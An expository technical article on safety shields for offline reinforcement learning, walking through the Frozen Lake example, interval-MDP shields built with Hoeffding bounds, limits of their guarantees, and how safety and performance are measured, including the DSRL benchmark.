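# Shields in offline reinforcement learning: how their safety and performance are evaluated

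## What is a shield, and what changes when the data are fixed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. A shield is a separate component that blocks any of the agent's actions that fail a safety requirement. Most research on shields concerns agents that learn by trial and error, where the shield keeps the trials from doing damage. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and acts only once learning is over. This suits medicine, where records of what physicians did already exist and where Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out letting a partly trained program treat patients. Shields for offline learning are very new. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), who computed a shield from a limited dataset in *Robust Probabilistic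 Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier study of probabilistic shields in this setting.

### A lake with holes in it

A toy problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, which comes with a widely used software library of test environments, puts a player on a four-by-four grid:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The player starts at S and tries to cross the frozen squares (F) to the goal (G) without falling into a hole (H). The ice is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, with probability 1/3 each. A move off the edge leaves the player in place. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves.

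A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of such a problem. It has a set of states (here the 16 squares), a set of actions (left, right, up, down), a reward function, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, but it starts without knowing T.

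The square directly below the start has a hole on its right. A player there who presses "down" slides into the hole with probability 1/3. A player who presses "left" bumps against the edge, slides up or slides down, and cannot fall in on that move. An agent that learns online finds this out by falling in a few times, which is acceptable in a toy environment.

An offline agent instead learns from a finite dataset of recorded runs. The policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy. The learning algorithm can reuse these runs any number of times, but it cannot add new ones.

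Coverage means how often the dataset contains each state and action that matters. Suppose the records include "down" from that square only three times. The chance that none of the three ended in the hole is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If none did, an agent that estimates probabilities by counting would put the risk of the move at zero. With ten samples, the chance of seeing no falls is below 2 per cent. Datasets rarely cover everything well, but *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that they often don't need to, because an algorithm that treats uncertainty pessimistically needs coverage only of the region that the target policy can reach.

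Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the dataset and those the new policy encounters when it runs. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) distinguishes this from poor data coverage, though both leave the agent facing situations unlike its training data. For example, if the behaviour policy nearly always goes down the left-hand side of the lake, the dataset covers the right-hand side poorly. This causes no harm until a new policy goes along the top row and turns down between the two holes.

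Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy that never departs from the old behaviour cannot improve on it. Levine and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a known result on imitation. A learner that is given the best action for every state in the dataset may still err on a fraction ε of those states. Its expected number of mistakes over H steps can then grow as H²ε, because one mistake may carry it to states outside its training data, where it makes more. If the learner could collect the best actions for the states it visits itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, leaving aside a constant term. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes standard algorithms, run naively on a fixed dataset, as liable to fail catastrophically in this way.

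### How a shield works

*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea of a shield to the runtime monitoring of computer programs and the formal supervision of feedback controllers. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They wanted a shield to guarantee that the agent meets its specification while interfering as little as possible.

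A shield can be built from two inputs: a safety specification, which states precisely what must never happen, and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse model of every way the environment may respond. Together these define a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent wins by staying out of unsafe states forever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve this game backwards. The method starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it.

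The backward pass lets a shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Up to 2 litres a second may flow in, the outflow may be zero, and the inlet valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is not yet overflowing, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can be closed again.

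A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Preemptive shielding, or pre-shielding, limits the agent's choice to a list of safe actions. Post-posed shielding, or post-shielding, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm but requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield is easy to attach but can obscure the link between an action and its reward. The safety filters that engineers use for continuous actions, such as steering angles, are post-shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many use control barrier functions, which define a safe region of states.

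Post-shielding works on a policy that has already stopped learning, and that policy needs no information about the shield. For agents trained behind a post-shield, Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalising unsafe choices or crediting them with the reward of the substitute action. With either method, the finished policy can still make unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on.

### Absolute and probabilistic shields

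The backward construction gives an absolute guarantee because it guards against everything the environment might do, however unlikely. On the frozen lake, it first removes the square in the second row between two holes, since every move from there can end in a hole. The square below has only one move that avoids the hole beside it, "left", but this move can slide the player up into the square just removed, so the construction removes that square too. Repeating this step removes every other frozen square below the top row. Only the top row remains, and the only move permitted there is "up". The shielded player pushes against the edge of the map until its hundred moves run out, so it never falls into a hole but never reaches the goal either. The best unshielded policy, with no limit on moves, would reach the goal about 82 per cent of the time.

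Probabilistic shields accept some risk. In the definition that Könighofer and colleagues use, an action is safe if, after it, the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold ε. The computation runs over the number of steps left:

x(s, h) = minimum over actions a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here x(s, h) is the lowest achievable risk from state s with h steps left. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and with no steps left it equals 0 everywhere else. The shield compares the sum for a single action, before taking the minimum, with ε. The horizon is finite because a small risk that recurs at every step makes reaching an unsafe state practically certain in the long run, so an infinite horizon would bring back most of the absolute shield's conservatism.

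If no action meets the threshold, no shield exists, and the practical remedy is to relax the requirement. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold relative to the safest available action, so at least one action is always permitted, however dangerous the state.

The word "minimal" in the definition assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but nothing requires it to. In an example from the 2025 review, action A is harmless, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could always switch to A afterwards. A policy that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent, and the shield never intervenes. Shields that track the risk already taken exist, but they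 are harder to compute and tend to be more conservative. Galesloot and colleagues also leave past risk out of their offline shield. The threshold of a probabilistic shield therefore does not give the failure rate of the agent behind it, which has to be computed or measured separately.

The amount of risk a shield allows also affects performance. In a demonstration in the 2025 review, a simulated drone delivers a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance that wind pushes it off course. The shields look 20 steps ahead and have risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds produced fewer violations during training. But the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-threshold agent, which took a long detour around the building.

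### The model behind the guarantee

All of these calculations use a model. For probabilistic shields, it is usually called the safety-relevant MDP, and it includes only what affects safety, such as the drone's position and the wind, leaving out details such as the temperature or the delivery address. The shield's guarantee depends on how accurate this model is. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the agent wins by definition and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. They call the need for a model the main downside of their method and say it is unavoidable.

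### What changes offline

Shielding largely loses its original purpose when the data are fixed. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the specification during both learning and execution, but an offline agent takes no actions in the world while it learns, and anything that went wrong during data collection has already happened.

Fixing the data also limits what we can infer about offline shields from the older experiments. In one of them, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Part of the usual explanation for such gains is that a shielded agent spends less time in unsafe regions and gathers more experience in safe ones. The two cars therefore learned from different data. Offline, the shielded and unshielded agents receive the same dataset, so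 differences in training data can't explain any advantage the shield gives.

When the data are fixed, the hard part of building a shield is getting a model of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues call a ready-made safety-relevant MDP "generally unrealistic to assume" and build theirs from the dataset, with an interval around each transition probability to allow for sampling error. They still assume a list of unsafe and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. Because the shield and the policy then use the same dataset, the gaps that mislead the policy also affect the shield. If a dangerous move appears only three times in the data and happens to end safely each time, it will look harmless to the agent, and a shield that relies on plain counting will allow it. A careful behaviour policy can make this worse, since it seldom goes near unsafe states and leaves few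 records of what happens there. Taking the model from experts or a simulator avoids the gaps in the data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that model is.

Designers also have to decide where the shield acts, and there are three options:

- **On training only.** Galesloot and colleagues remove blocked actions while the algorithm is improving the policy, before it has run even once. In a small problem with a table of states, the finished policy gives those actions a probability of zero, and nothing needs to monitor it afterwards.
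- **On deployment only.** The algorithm trains the policy without regard to the shield, and a post-shield then corrects it as it runs. This suits neural network policies that somebody else has trained. The risk is distribution shift, because each correction can move the agent to a state that the policy would not have reached by itself and that its training data may not cover.
- **On both.** For a table-based policy that already excludes every blocked action, keeping the same shield on at run time adds nothing. A neural network may respect the restriction only approximately, and there the second check has work to do.

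These arrangements require different measurements. Evaluators can count how often a run-time shield intervenes, but if the shield was used only during training, they have to measure its effect through the finished policy's behavior.

### Two meanings of "offline shielding"

A literature search for "offline shielding" will mostly turn up something else, because in older papers the phrase describes when the shield is computed, not how the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues used it in 2020 for shields computed by analysing every combination of state and action before the run begins. The work this takes grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Their own "online shielding" analyses only the states the agent could soon reach, and does so during the run. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. With either kind of shield, the agent could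 be learning by ordinary trial and error. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues is offline in both senses, because they compute it in advance and for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset.

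## How is a shield computed from a fixed dataset, and what does its guarantee cover?

Galesloot and colleagues guard against gaps in the data by putting an interval around each transition probability and judging each action by the worst case the intervals allow. An action with few records has wide intervals and usually a bad worst case, so the shield tends to block it until there is enough data to show that it is safe. They assume that the list of possible transitions, which they call the graph of the problem, is known.

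### From counts to intervals

The construction starts with counting. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times that action led to state s′. The simplest estimate of the transition probability is the observed frequency:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. In the form that Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) give in *What Are the Odds?*, the two differ by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of samples. In their example, a die that may be loaded shows no ones in five throws. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.55, so the chance of throwing a one lies between 0 and 0.55, a wide range because the sample is small.

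A shield needs all of its intervals to be right at once. If each of 800 intervals had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 80 of them might be. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error equally among the transitions. This works because of the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. With K transitions and a total allowed error of δ, the margin becomes

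η(s, a) = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N(s, a) )

and the interval for each transition is

[ max(ξ, T̂ − η), min(1, T̂ + η) ]

The constant ξ is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁸ in the experiments, that keeps the probability of every transition in the graph above zero. Transitions outside the graph get a probability of zero.

The result is an interval MDP, a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP's transition probabilities all lie within these intervals. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, and the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists Hoeffding's inequality among the usual ways to obtain one. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same method for a learner that, unlike an offline one, can collect more data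 whenever the intervals are too wide.

### From intervals to allowed actions

The safety requirement is a reach-avoid specification: the agent must reach a target state without entering an unsafe state first. Let V(s) be the probability of managing this from state s, when the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are as unfavourable as the intervals permit. V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else it satisfies

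V(s) = max over actions a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = min over T of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the minimum covers every probability distribution T that fits inside the intervals for s and a. It's easy to find. Give each possible next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability to the worst next state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until the total is 1.

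On the frozen lake, pressing "down" beside a hole has three outcomes, each with a true probability of 1/3. Suppose each outcome makes up about a third of 100 records and the margin is 0.22. The interval for the probability of falling in then runs from 0.11 to 0.55, and the worst-case calculation uses 0.55.

Solving the equations means repeating this calculation over all states until the values settle. Galesloot and colleagues use Storm, an existing program for checking probabilistic models. If the values start from zero outside the target states, they only rise, so stopping too soon underestimates safety and makes the shield stricter. If a shield computes the probability of reaching unsafe states, stopping too soon underestimates the risk and makes the shield more permissive. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*,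 point out that ordinary iteration approaches this risk from below, so they use special algorithms to get an upper bound.

The last step compares each action with a threshold θ. The shield allows

A(s) = { a : Q(s, a) > 1 − θ }

and blocks the rest. Galesloot and colleagues call the allowed actions θ-safe. With θ = 0.2, an action passes if the agent can still meet the specification afterwards with a worst-case probability above 0.8.

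### How many records an action needs

One of the paper's test problems has 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes for each action, which makes K = 800 transitions. The total allowed error δ is 0.1, so ln(2K/δ) = ln 16,000 ≈ 9.68. The second column below uses the formula above. The third instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend because it is designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

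| Records of the action | Hoeffding margin | Clopper–Pearson upper limit for an outcome never observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

An action might be able to lead straight to an unsafe state but never have done so in the dataset. If its other outcomes are perfectly safe and θ = 0.2, the shield allows the action only once the margin falls below 0.2, which takes 122 records without a failure. With 100 such records, the shield still blocks it.

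Longer routes need more data because the calculation uses the worst-case risk at every step. Suppose a fall is possible at each step of a corridor, but the dataset has 1,000 records of each step and none of them shows a fall. The worst-case chance of surviving is 0.93 for one step, 0.81 for three and 0.75 for four. At θ = 0.2, a three-step route therefore passes and a four-step route fails, even though the true risk could be zero at every step.

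A stricter threshold requires far more data. For their largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, Galesloot and colleagues set θ to 0.01. Even with only 800 transitions, getting the margin below 0.01 would take about 48,400 records of a single action in a single state. No realistic dataset contains that many for every position of the player and two ghosts. A move that could run straight into a ghost will therefore almost never qualify as θ-safe, no matter how rarely it does so in the data.

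The number of transitions has only a weak effect on the margin because it appears inside a logarithm. Ten thousand times as many transitions would widen the margin by only 40 per cent if each action had the same number of records. A large problem widens the margin mainly because the same dataset has to cover more states, which leaves fewer records for each action.

Tighter confidence intervals would reduce the amount of data needed. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the same formal guarantee as Hoeffding's inequality but requires 44 clean records instead of 122 in one case, and about 960 instead of 48,400 in another. Meggendorfer and colleagues also use the error allowance more efficiently. For example, if an action has only two possible outcomes, the interval for one determines the interval for the other, so the allowance doesn't have to be divided between them. In their experiments, these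 improvements together reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100. Galesloot and colleagues mention that tighter intervals exist and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

Intervals can also be too narrow. Plain counting is equivalent to using an interval of zero width. If an action has a true risk of 25 per cent and appears 100 times in the data, the risk estimated by plain counting is below 20 per cent in about one dataset in ten, and a shield with θ = 0.2 would allow the action.

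The "linearly updating intervals" of Suilen and colleagues are a less extreme case. They start with a wide interval that counts as a few imaginary samples, which real data gradually outweigh. With a starting interval of nearly [0, 1] and a weight of 10 samples, the width after 1,000 records is about 0.01. But for an outcome with a true probability of 1/2, the observed frequency typically varies by 0.016 from one dataset to another, so the interval would contain the true value only about a quarter of the time. Suilen and colleagues got good policies from these intervals in their experiments, but *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the resulting model is not guaranteed to include the true MDP. A shield built on that model would therefore have no proven guarantee.

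The effect of a given threshold also depends on the size of the dataset. With more data, the intervals shrink, the worst cases improve, and more actions pass the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues found it hard to find one value of θ that worked for both small and large datasets, and chose values that suit small ones.

### What the theorem covers

The paper's main theorem is that if θ is feasible, meaning that every state has at least one θ-safe action, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actions allowed by the shield are also θ-safe in the true MDP. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities at once. The true MDP is then one of those over which the minimum was computed, so the true Q(s, a) can't be lower than the computed value for any state and action. The guarantee therefore covers all states and actions together.

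This probability is over the random draw of the dataset. With δ = 0.1, if many teams each collected their own dataset and computed a shield from it, at least 90 per cent of the shields would allow only θ-safe actions. The others might contain a mistake, which would be present in every episode. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that 90 per cent of episodes are safe, and a team with a single dataset can't use it to tell whether its own shield contains a mistake. The paper's phrase "conditioned on a dataset" is misleading, because once the dataset is fixed, the intervals either contain the true values or they don't.

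The guarantee works in one direction only. A blocked action may be perfectly safe but poorly recorded.

The theorem also depends on the list of unsafe states and the graph supplied with the data. If the list omits a dangerous state, the calculation treats it like any other state. A transition missing from the graph has probability zero in every MDP that the intervals allow, so the worst case excludes it even if it appears in the dataset.

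Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a method that does not need the graph, only a lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists, but it takes more data. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1 per cent, for instance, about 900 records of an action reduce the chance of having missed a particular outcome to the error allowed per transition in the 800-transition problem. For actions with fewer records, that chance would be higher than the allowed error.

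When data are scarce, much of the shield's knowledge comes from the graph. For example, an action that either reaches the target or leaves the agent where it is has a worst-case value of 1 even with no records. The graph rules out any other outcome and the constant ξ keeps the probability of success above zero, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. At a success rate of 10⁻⁸ per attempt, this could take a hundred million attempts, but the specification has no time limit, so the delay doesn't lower the action's value. Methods for safe policy improvement look for a policy that is probably no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do not always assume a known graph.

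Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Suilen and colleagues justify this assumption by the Markov property. Because what happens next depends only on the current state and action, they treat each visit to a state-action pair as an independent sample. This justification fails if the recorded state leaves out something relevant, such as a symptom that a physician saw but did not write down, or if the environment changes between data collection and deployment. When Suilen and colleagues tested learners in an environment that changed partway through, they left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee no longer applied.

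### When no action passes

The feasibility condition can fail even when the exact probabilities are known, as it does on the four-by-four frozen lake at θ = 0.2. (Galesloot and colleagues use an eight-by-eight lake, so these figures are not theirs.) With no limit on moves, the best possible chance of reaching the goal from the start is 0.82, so the start square passes. On the square directly below it, "left" also gives a chance of 0.82 and "down" gives 0.55, and the shield correctly blocks "down". But the best action gives a chance of only 0.53 on the square between two holes, and 0.76 on the square below that. Neither square has a θ-safe action, so the theorem doesn't apply to this lake at that threshold.

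With estimated probabilities, the start square has no θ-safe action either, because its value of 0.82 is so close to the required 0.8 that fairly small margins of error push the worst case below the threshold. By a rough calculation, the dataset would need more than 30,000 records of every move before the start square had a θ-safe action.

The agent has to act even in a state where no action passes, so Galesloot and colleagues' shield allows the action closest to the threshold there, together with every action whose value is within a tolerance κ of it. The theorem assumes that this fallback is never needed, so it does not guarantee that actions allowed this way are θ-safe. Könighofer and colleagues also recommend a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available, for states outside the region where a shield can guarantee safety.

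With very little data, the fallback can make the shield permissive instead of cautious. If there is no data for the four-by-four lake, every interval runs from nearly 0 to 1, and the worst case is close to the two-player game on which absolute shields are based. Waiting in the top row is safe but never reaches the goal, so it counts as failure under a reach-avoid specification. Every other plan can end in a hole. The value of every action in every frozen square is therefore practically zero. With κ = 0.02, the tolerance that Galesloot and colleagues chose for their lake, all actions are within κ of the best one, so the shield blocks none of them.

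The paper doesn't report how often its shields relied on the fallback. It also gives two values of the tolerance κ for one of the test problems, 0.05 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix. A tolerance of 0.5 would allow actions far more dangerous than the safest one. The experiments can still show whether the complete method works, including the fallback, but they don't directly test the theorem.

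### The effect of the prior

There is a further gap between the theorem and the implementation. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency k/N, where k is the number of times an outcome appears in N records. Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on a different estimate, which starts from a prior, an assumption about the probabilities made before seeing any data. In effect, it adds α − 1 imaginary records of each possible outcome. With m possible outcomes, the estimate is

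T̃ = (k + α − 1) / (N + m(α − 1))

For the problem with 800 transitions, α is 5 and m is 4, so an outcome that occurs k times in N records has an estimated probability of (k + 4)/(N + 16). This pulls every estimate towards 1/4. An outcome that never occurs in 100 records gets an estimate of 0.03, and one that occurs every time gets 0.90.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the shifted estimate, because the margin doesn't include the shift. For example, suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.796 and the dataset contains 50 records of the action, which gives a margin of 0.311. If the outcome occurs in 28 or fewer of the records, the interval around the shifted estimate lies entirely below the true value. The probability of this is 0.00014, slightly more than the 0.000125 allowed for each transition. An interval centred on the observed frequency would exclude the true value with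 a probability below one in a million.

A heavier prior makes the problem much worse. For Pac-Man, Galesloot and colleagues set α to 10, as Suilen and colleagues did in their experiments. With 800 transitions and four outcomes per action, this prior would add 36 imaginary records. If the dataset contained 36 real records and an outcome had a true probability of 0.99, its interval would miss the true value in about 30 per cent of datasets.

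This probably matters little for safety at the settings for the 800-transition problem. The prior lowers the estimate only for outcomes that occur more than a quarter of the time, and an outcome that common is already too dangerous to pass at θ = 0.2 if it leads directly to an unsafe state. For rarer dangers, the prior raises the estimate, which makes the shield more cautious. This reasoning covers only a single dangerous outcome and does not prove the same for whole routes, where many shifted estimates combine.

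Suilen and colleagues call their version of the guarantee a direct application of Hoeffding's inequality, although they too centre their intervals on a prior-based estimate. In their tests, the policy usually performed at least as well as the worst case computed from interval models, though they report some exceptions. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid intervals based on priors because they see no way to justify a particular prior for an unknown MDP.

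The choice of test problem can also make a prior look better than it is. On the standard frozen lake, the three outcomes of a move are equally likely, so a prior that treats all outcomes alike is exactly correct before any data arrive, except at the edges. The theorem would be easy to repair, either by centring the intervals on the observed frequency or by widening the margin by the size of the shift.

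### Safe actions can add up to an unsafe policy

Suppose now that all the intervals are correct and every state has a θ-safe action. The shielded policy can still be almost certain to fail. The following example is not from the paper. An agent is in a state with two actions:

- **Finish** reaches the target for certain.
- **Gamble** leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state.

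The agent's best option is to finish at once, so V = 1. The value of "finish" is 1, and the value of "gamble" is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With θ = 0.2, both values exceed 0.8, so the shield allows both actions. But a policy that always gambles fails within n steps with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for 10 steps and more than 99 per cent for 50. With no time limit, it fails with probability 1.

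More data wouldn't help, since the example already uses exact probabilities. As in the four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, the problem arises because Q(s, a) doesn't include past risk. A policy can stay within a total risk of 20 per cent only if it gambles in at most 71 per cent of its choices, and the shield doesn't enforce this limit.

If each gamble earned a reward and finishing earned none, the policy with the highest return would gamble every time. *Wet Chicken*, one of the paper's test problems, has a similar incentive because a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to the edge of a waterfall.

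Galesloot and colleagues call a policy θ-safe if it uses only θ-safe actions. They prove that their shielded version of SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the old policy wherever data are scarce, produces such policies with high probability. The term is easy to misread, because a θ-safe policy, such as the always-gambling policy, can still fail with probability greater than θ.

Galesloot and colleagues disregard past risk "for tractability purposes" and refer to the review by Könighofer and colleagues for the reasons. One alternative is to allow only actions that remain acceptable however the agent behaves later. In the example, that would rule out gambling altogether, and in many problems it would block every action even though safe policies exist. Another alternative is to track past risk, but this restricts an agent because of dangers it has already survived. Ignoring past risk makes the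 shield a table of allowed actions for each state, which fits easily into existing algorithms for improving policies.

To limit the total risk, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a safety level to each state, which is the highest probability of failure still permitted from there. When the agent acts, it must assign levels to the possible next states so that their average, weighted by probability, does not exceed its current level. In the example, an agent that starts with a level of 0.2 can gamble once if its level after surviving is at most 0.11, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2. A second gamble leaves it with a level of about 0.01. A third would carry a risk of 0.1, which exceeds that level, so the agent can no longer choose to gamble outright. Its total risk from the two gambles is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, within the limit of 0.2.

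They prove that any policy that chooses its actions based on the current state and safety level stays within the limit on total risk. They also observe that an earlier probabilistic shield, from 2020, gave no such guarantee and could violate the safety requirement in practice. Galesloot and colleagues cite that 2020 work as an example of the kind of shield they build.

The stronger guarantee requires solving a larger problem, in which every state has a continuous number attached, and knowing the exact transition probabilities that affect safety. Other recent designs also budget risk. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own allowance and keeps the total failure probability below ε if the allowances sum to at most ε. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with a remaining budget of expected cost and does not need a known model. Both are designed for agents that learn by interacting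 with their environment.

A simpler option for an offline agent is to leave the table of allowed actions unchanged and, after training, use the same interval MDP to compute the trained policy's worst-case failure probability. This calculation doesn't assume that the policy will act as safely as possible later. For the policy that always gambles, the worst-case failure probability would be 1.

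## How are safety and performance measured?

In a small problem with known transition probabilities, evaluators can compute exactly how often a trained policy fails. In larger problems, they have to run the policy for a number of episodes and summarise the results. Every common summary omits some information, and the best-known benchmark for offline agents uses the average cost per episode, which is easy to misread.

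### Return and violations

The standard measure of performance is the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy could produce. It reflects safety only as far as the reward does. On the frozen lake, a player who falls into a hole gets a return of 0, and so does a player who pushes against the edge until the moves run out. Some test problems attach a large penalty to failure, so a negative return indicates an unsafe run. Even then, a policy that fails more often can have a higher expected return than a safer one if the returns from its other runs are high enough.

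The share of episodes with at least one violation measures safety more directly. However, it counts minor and serious violations the same, and an episode with one violation the same as an episode with fifty. It also depends on episode length. A 0.1 per cent risk of violation at each step becomes a risk of about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000.

A policy can also keep its violation rate low by failing at its task, so violation rates need to be reported with success rates. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, trained agents on historical ship tracks from the Singapore Strait and measured how often each agent got too close to other vessels. The method with the lowest violation rate, 0.11, had a success rate of zero, while the expert tracks had a violation rate of 0.3 and a success rate of 100 per cent.

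### Total cost

Many test problems count unsafe events with a second signal, the cost. The total cost of an episode is the sum over its steps, C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. The usual requirement is that the expected total cost does not exceed a cost limit κ.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 19 test episodes and 100 in the twentieth. Its average cost is 5, which is within a limit of 10. The table compares it with two steadier policies.

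| Cost in 20 episodes | Average cost | Average ÷ limit of 10 | Episodes with any cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 19 episodes, 100 in one | 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 in every episode | 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 in every episode | 11 | 1.1 | 100% | 100% |

The first two policies get the same score. The third fails, although the total cost of its worst episode is only about a ninth of that of the first policy's worst. "Violation" can mean either any unsafe event or a total cost above the limit, and the last two columns show that these two definitions can rank policies in opposite orders.

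Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes that go over the limit can't exceed the average cost per episode divided by the limit (Markov's inequality). For the first policy, this cap is 50 per cent, and the actual share is 5 per cent.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two quantities apart in their theory. If their assumptions put the expected cost at least m below the limit, then the probability that an episode stays within the limit is at least

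1 − exp( −m² / 2Hc² )

where H is the number of steps and c is the highest possible cost of a step. This can be a weak guarantee. For 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a limit of 20 and an expected cost of at most 10, the formula guarantees a probability of only 5 per cent. Markov's inequality already gives 50 per cent.

Total cost also doesn't show what went wrong. In the driving tasks of the benchmark described next, collisions, leaving the road and speeding all add to the same total.

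### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is the standard benchmark for offline learning under a cost limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes its 38 simulated tasks, each with a fixed dataset. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium and involve simple robots that steer around hazards or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where episodes are mostly shorter, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

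Liu and colleagues collected most of the DSRL data by training agents online under many cost limits and recording their runs. They thinned out runs with similar rewards and costs, leaving about 75,000 runs. Because the datasets contain plenty of unsafe behaviour by design, a good score on DSRL does not show that a method can learn from the records of a careful physician or driver.

The benchmark reports two scores:

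normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

Here R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and the benchmark compares safe policies by their reward.

A safe policy may be unable to reach a normalised reward of 1. In many of the datasets the highest rewards come with high costs, so under a tight cost limit the best possible score may be well below 1. In tasks with random starting positions, the highest reward may come from a single lucky start with a clear path to the goal, which no policy could match on average. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. On one running task, the algorithm BCQ-Lag scored 1.05 with 18 times the allowed cost. Another algorithm, CPQ, was safe but useless on the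 driving tasks, with an average normalised reward of −0.06 and a normalised cost of 0.06.

Liu and colleagues train each algorithm under three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks. They use three random seeds for each limit, which fix the random choices in training, such as the neural network's initial weights. They run each trained policy for 20 episodes, so every published score is an average over 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 episodes.

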